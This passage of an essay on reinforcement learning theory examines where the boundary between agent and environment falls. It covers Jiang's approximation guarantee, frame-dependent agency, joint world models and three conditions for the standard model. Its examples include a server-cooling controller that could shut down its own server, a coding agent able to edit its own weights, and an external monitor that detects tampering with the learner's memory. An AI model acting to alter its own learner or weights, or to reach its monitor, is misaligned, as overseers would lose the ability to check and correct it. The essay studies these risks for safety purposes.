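The next function, f₂, is the candidate with the smallest average squared error against these targets. The algorithm repeats this for k rounds and then chooses the actions with the highest values under the last function.

The learning algorithm uses states only as inputs to the candidate functions. A red screen that passes through the pre-processor gets the same prediction, 0.5, whether we count the pre-processor as part of the function or part of the environment. So the targets, errors and final policy are the same too.

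Jiang's analysis follows the same restriction, referring to states and actions only through the candidates' outputs, averaged over data that a policy could naturally produce. In place of Q*, it uses a candidate f* that predicts correctly on average, though perhaps not in every state. In the colour game with one action, f* and the guarantee are both 0.5 wherever the boundary is drawn.

For longer tasks, if the candidates and the data meet certain conditions, the guarantee is

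final policy's return ≥ return from f*'s policy − 2/(1 − γ) × (√(Cε)/(1 − γ) + γᵏVmax)

where Vmax is the largest possible return and ε now limits the error in each round. If γ is 0.9, rewards are at most 1 and ε is 0, then Vmax is 10. After 100 rounds, the final policy falls short of f*'s policy by at most 20 × 0.9¹⁰⁰ × 10, or about 0.005. Moving the pre-processor changes none of these terms.

The expected return of a fixed policy from the start of a task doesn't depend on the boundary either. We can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the returns, without deciding where the agent ends. This suggests that we can test any boundary by checking whether the returns the model predicts match the returns the policies actually get. In the example of the blow to the head, they don't match.

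### Why the learner is different

Moving a pre-processor across the boundary between agent and environment only regroups the steps of a calculation. The pre-processor g turns a raw image x into g(x), and the learner calculates f(g(x), a). The result is the same whichever side g is on. Jiang treats the boundary as a free choice only once the function approximation scheme is fixed.

The learner selects which candidate function to use. If we move its memory θ and its learning rule to the environment's side, nothing on the agent's side can make that selection, and we get the closed process described earlier, which has no open decisions. Jiang's guarantee compares several policies the learner might have ended up with, but the closed process contains only the learning that actually happens.

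Jiang's set-up also rules out damage to the learner. The learner receives data that someone has already collected, so its actions can't affect that data or its memory. Dirt on a camera would change g, but a designer could add the dirt to the environment's state and let the learner work with dirty images. To treat a scrambled θ the same way, the designer would have to add the learner's memory to the state, which leads back to the closed process.

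### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues, who include Satinder Singh, use Jiang's result in a broader argument about what makes something an agent. They start from a definition with four conditions and argue that an observer has to make a choice before checking each one. These four choices form a "frame".

| Condition for agency | What the observer chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It has a boundary | What counts as inside | A stick in a person's hand could count as part of the person |
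| It is the source of its actions | Which causes to include | A wall "acts" by falling, but the energy comes from a wrecking ball |
| It has a goal | Which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat stuck at 20°C could have 20°C as its goal |
| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed policy acts differently in different states, but never changes its response to any one state |

On this view, whether a thermostat is an agent depends on the frame we choose. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition and proof to later work. Their examples show that several frames are often plausible, which is weaker than showing that the choice between them is arbitrary. They leave open how to choose, but mention the possibility of preferring the frame that best predicts or explains the system.

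Frame-dependence supports Barto and Singh in drawing one boundary around the RL agent and another around the organism, but predictions made within a frame can still be wrong. For example, the choice of frame may determine whether a stunned animal is still an agent, but it doesn't affect whether the animal ever eats again.

### A standard model of the agent

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* calls for a canonical mathematical model of an agent, to go with the MDP, which models the environment. An algorithm such as Q-learning can't be that model, because it is only one way to build an agent. Without a general model of agents, researchers struggle even to define the difference between agents that use a model of the world and agents that don't.

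The minimal definition in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* is too broad to draw such distinctions. It treats agents and environments symmetrically, so it leaves out whatever is special to agents.

The more recent *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) defines a model of the environment, a model of the agent, and a joint model of the two together. The joint model treats two histories as the same state if they give the same probabilities for all future actions and observations. For an animal that always eats when hungry and rests when sated, the joint model has two states that alternate forever. If the animal sometimes hit its head and from then on only rested, the joint model would need a third state for the time after the blow.

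The joint model can therefore represent damage to the learner. But it takes no input from outside, so the animal can't use it to predict the result of an action it never takes. The environment model allows that prediction, which is a good reason to keep both models. All three models still start from a fixed set of actions and observations.

### Three conditions

The usual model should predict returns correctly if it describes the environment accurately and three further conditions hold:

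- No action available to the agent can reach its learner.
- The agent computes quickly compared with changes in the world.
- Nothing in the world copies or predicts the agent.

A deployed system can break all of them. Suppose a learning controller cools a server room, and its program runs on one of the servers. The controller gets reward for saving electricity and loses reward when the room is too warm.

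#### Actions that reach the learner

If the controller turns off the cooling for long enough, its own server overheats and shuts down. In the model, the controller can always turn the cooling back on at the next step, so the model underestimates the risk. A coding agent that can edit the files that store its own weights can affect its learner more directly. Leike noted in 2016 that a system acting in the real world could in theory change its own hardware and software, but that the algorithms of the time usually had no access to their own workings. The self-modifying coding agents in *Mendel Gödel Machine* have some of this access by design.

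The state can leave out the learner, even if the learner can be destroyed, as long as the agent's actions don't affect the probability of its destruction. Suppose a power surge has a 1% chance of destroying the learner after each step, whatever the agent does. The designer can account for this by multiplying the discount factor by 0.99. For the hungry animal, this lowers γ from 0.9 to 0.891 and the value of being hungry from 5.26 to 4.85, which is the correct value given the risk.

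The lever from the earlier example meets this condition because it affects the critic but not the learner. The model assigns the correct value to pressing it, so even a harmless boundary doesn't guarantee that the agent will do what its designer wants.

#### Slow computation

Suppose the server room warms by 0.5°C a minute without cooling. If the controller takes two seconds to decide, the room warms by less than 0.02°C before the controller acts. If a software update gives the controller a planner that takes ten minutes, the room warms by 5°C.

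A designer can allow for a fixed delay. For example, if every decision takes effect one step late, the state can include the decision that has not yet taken effect. A delay that depends on how long the learner deliberates is harder to include, because the deliberation time depends on θ.

Leike defends dividing a robot's time into steps by pointing out that its electronics run at discrete frequencies anyway. This is a fair reply to the complaint that the real world is continuous, but a robot that acts 50 times a second still has to finish each calculation in 20 milliseconds. Even in chess, the condition that computing time doesn't matter fails when the program plays against a clock.

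#### Copies and predictors

Suppose the manufacturer installs the same controller in 1,000 buildings. Each copy tries cooling at different times and learns that it saves money by starting when the price of electricity drops. One building drawing 10 kilowatts has almost no effect on the price, but if all the copies adopt the new policy, they draw 10 megawatts at once, and the price may rise. The data each copy collected while the others were behaving differently no longer applies.

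The dualistic model allows for some kinds of prediction. In Leike's general version, the environment can respond to the whole history of actions and observations, so it can include an electricity supplier that forecasts demand from past meter readings. The model doesn't cover a supplier that runs a copy of the controller's program, because that supplier's prices depend on the program itself as well as on what the program has done.

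The dualistic model can also handle some worlds with other sophisticated learners. Leike constructs a class of agents that, unlike AIXI, can include one another among their hypotheses. Some of these agents use Thompson sampling. They repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and act for a while as if it were true. Leike proves that they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which none can gain much by changing its strategy alone. But in a single round with the feeding machines, the only equilibrium is for both animals to take, even though exact copies would do better by giving.

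Copies do less damage in chess because one side's gain is the other's loss. When a program plays against itself, a strategy that holds up against the best possible opponent also holds up against the copy. The three conditions are therefore enough to make the fixed boundary harmless, but it can sometimes be harmless even when one of them isn't met.

### Knowing when the line has failed

The server-room controller might meet all three conditions when installed and fail one a year later. The ordinary model cannot represent this change. Its predictions of the next state and reward can stay accurate after the learner has stopped working, as they did after the blow to the head.

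Demski and Garrabrant accept idealised models. They compare themselves to a theorist who studies a program nobody would run in order to understand the programs people do run. They object that embedded agents have to solve problems "different in kind" from the one AIXI idealises, so a closer approximation to AIXI would not help. This objection supports a further requirement, which they do not state, that a model of an agent in the world should include the conditions under which its own boundary fails. An engineer's formula for a spring, for example, comes with a maximum load beyond which it no longer applies.

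Designers also have a safety reason to want such a warning. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* considers agents that care only about how they make decisions, which might make them safer than agents that care about consequences. If such an agent came to regard itself as the entire universe, its preferences about its own decisions would become preferences about the state of the world, and it would lose that safety advantage.

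Lewandowski and colleagues' condition on a learner's input can fail in the required way, but we can check it only if we know the environment's exact dynamics, and nobody knows those for a server room.

As a rougher check, a second computer could rerun the controller's learning rule on its recorded inputs and compare the result with the controller's actual memory. If the two differ, something other than learning has changed the memory. Timestamps could show whether decisions are arriving too late. Copies of the program are harder to detect, because one controller's records don't show how many other buildings run it. The second computer must be somewhere the controller's actions can't reach, so it can't be in the same server room.
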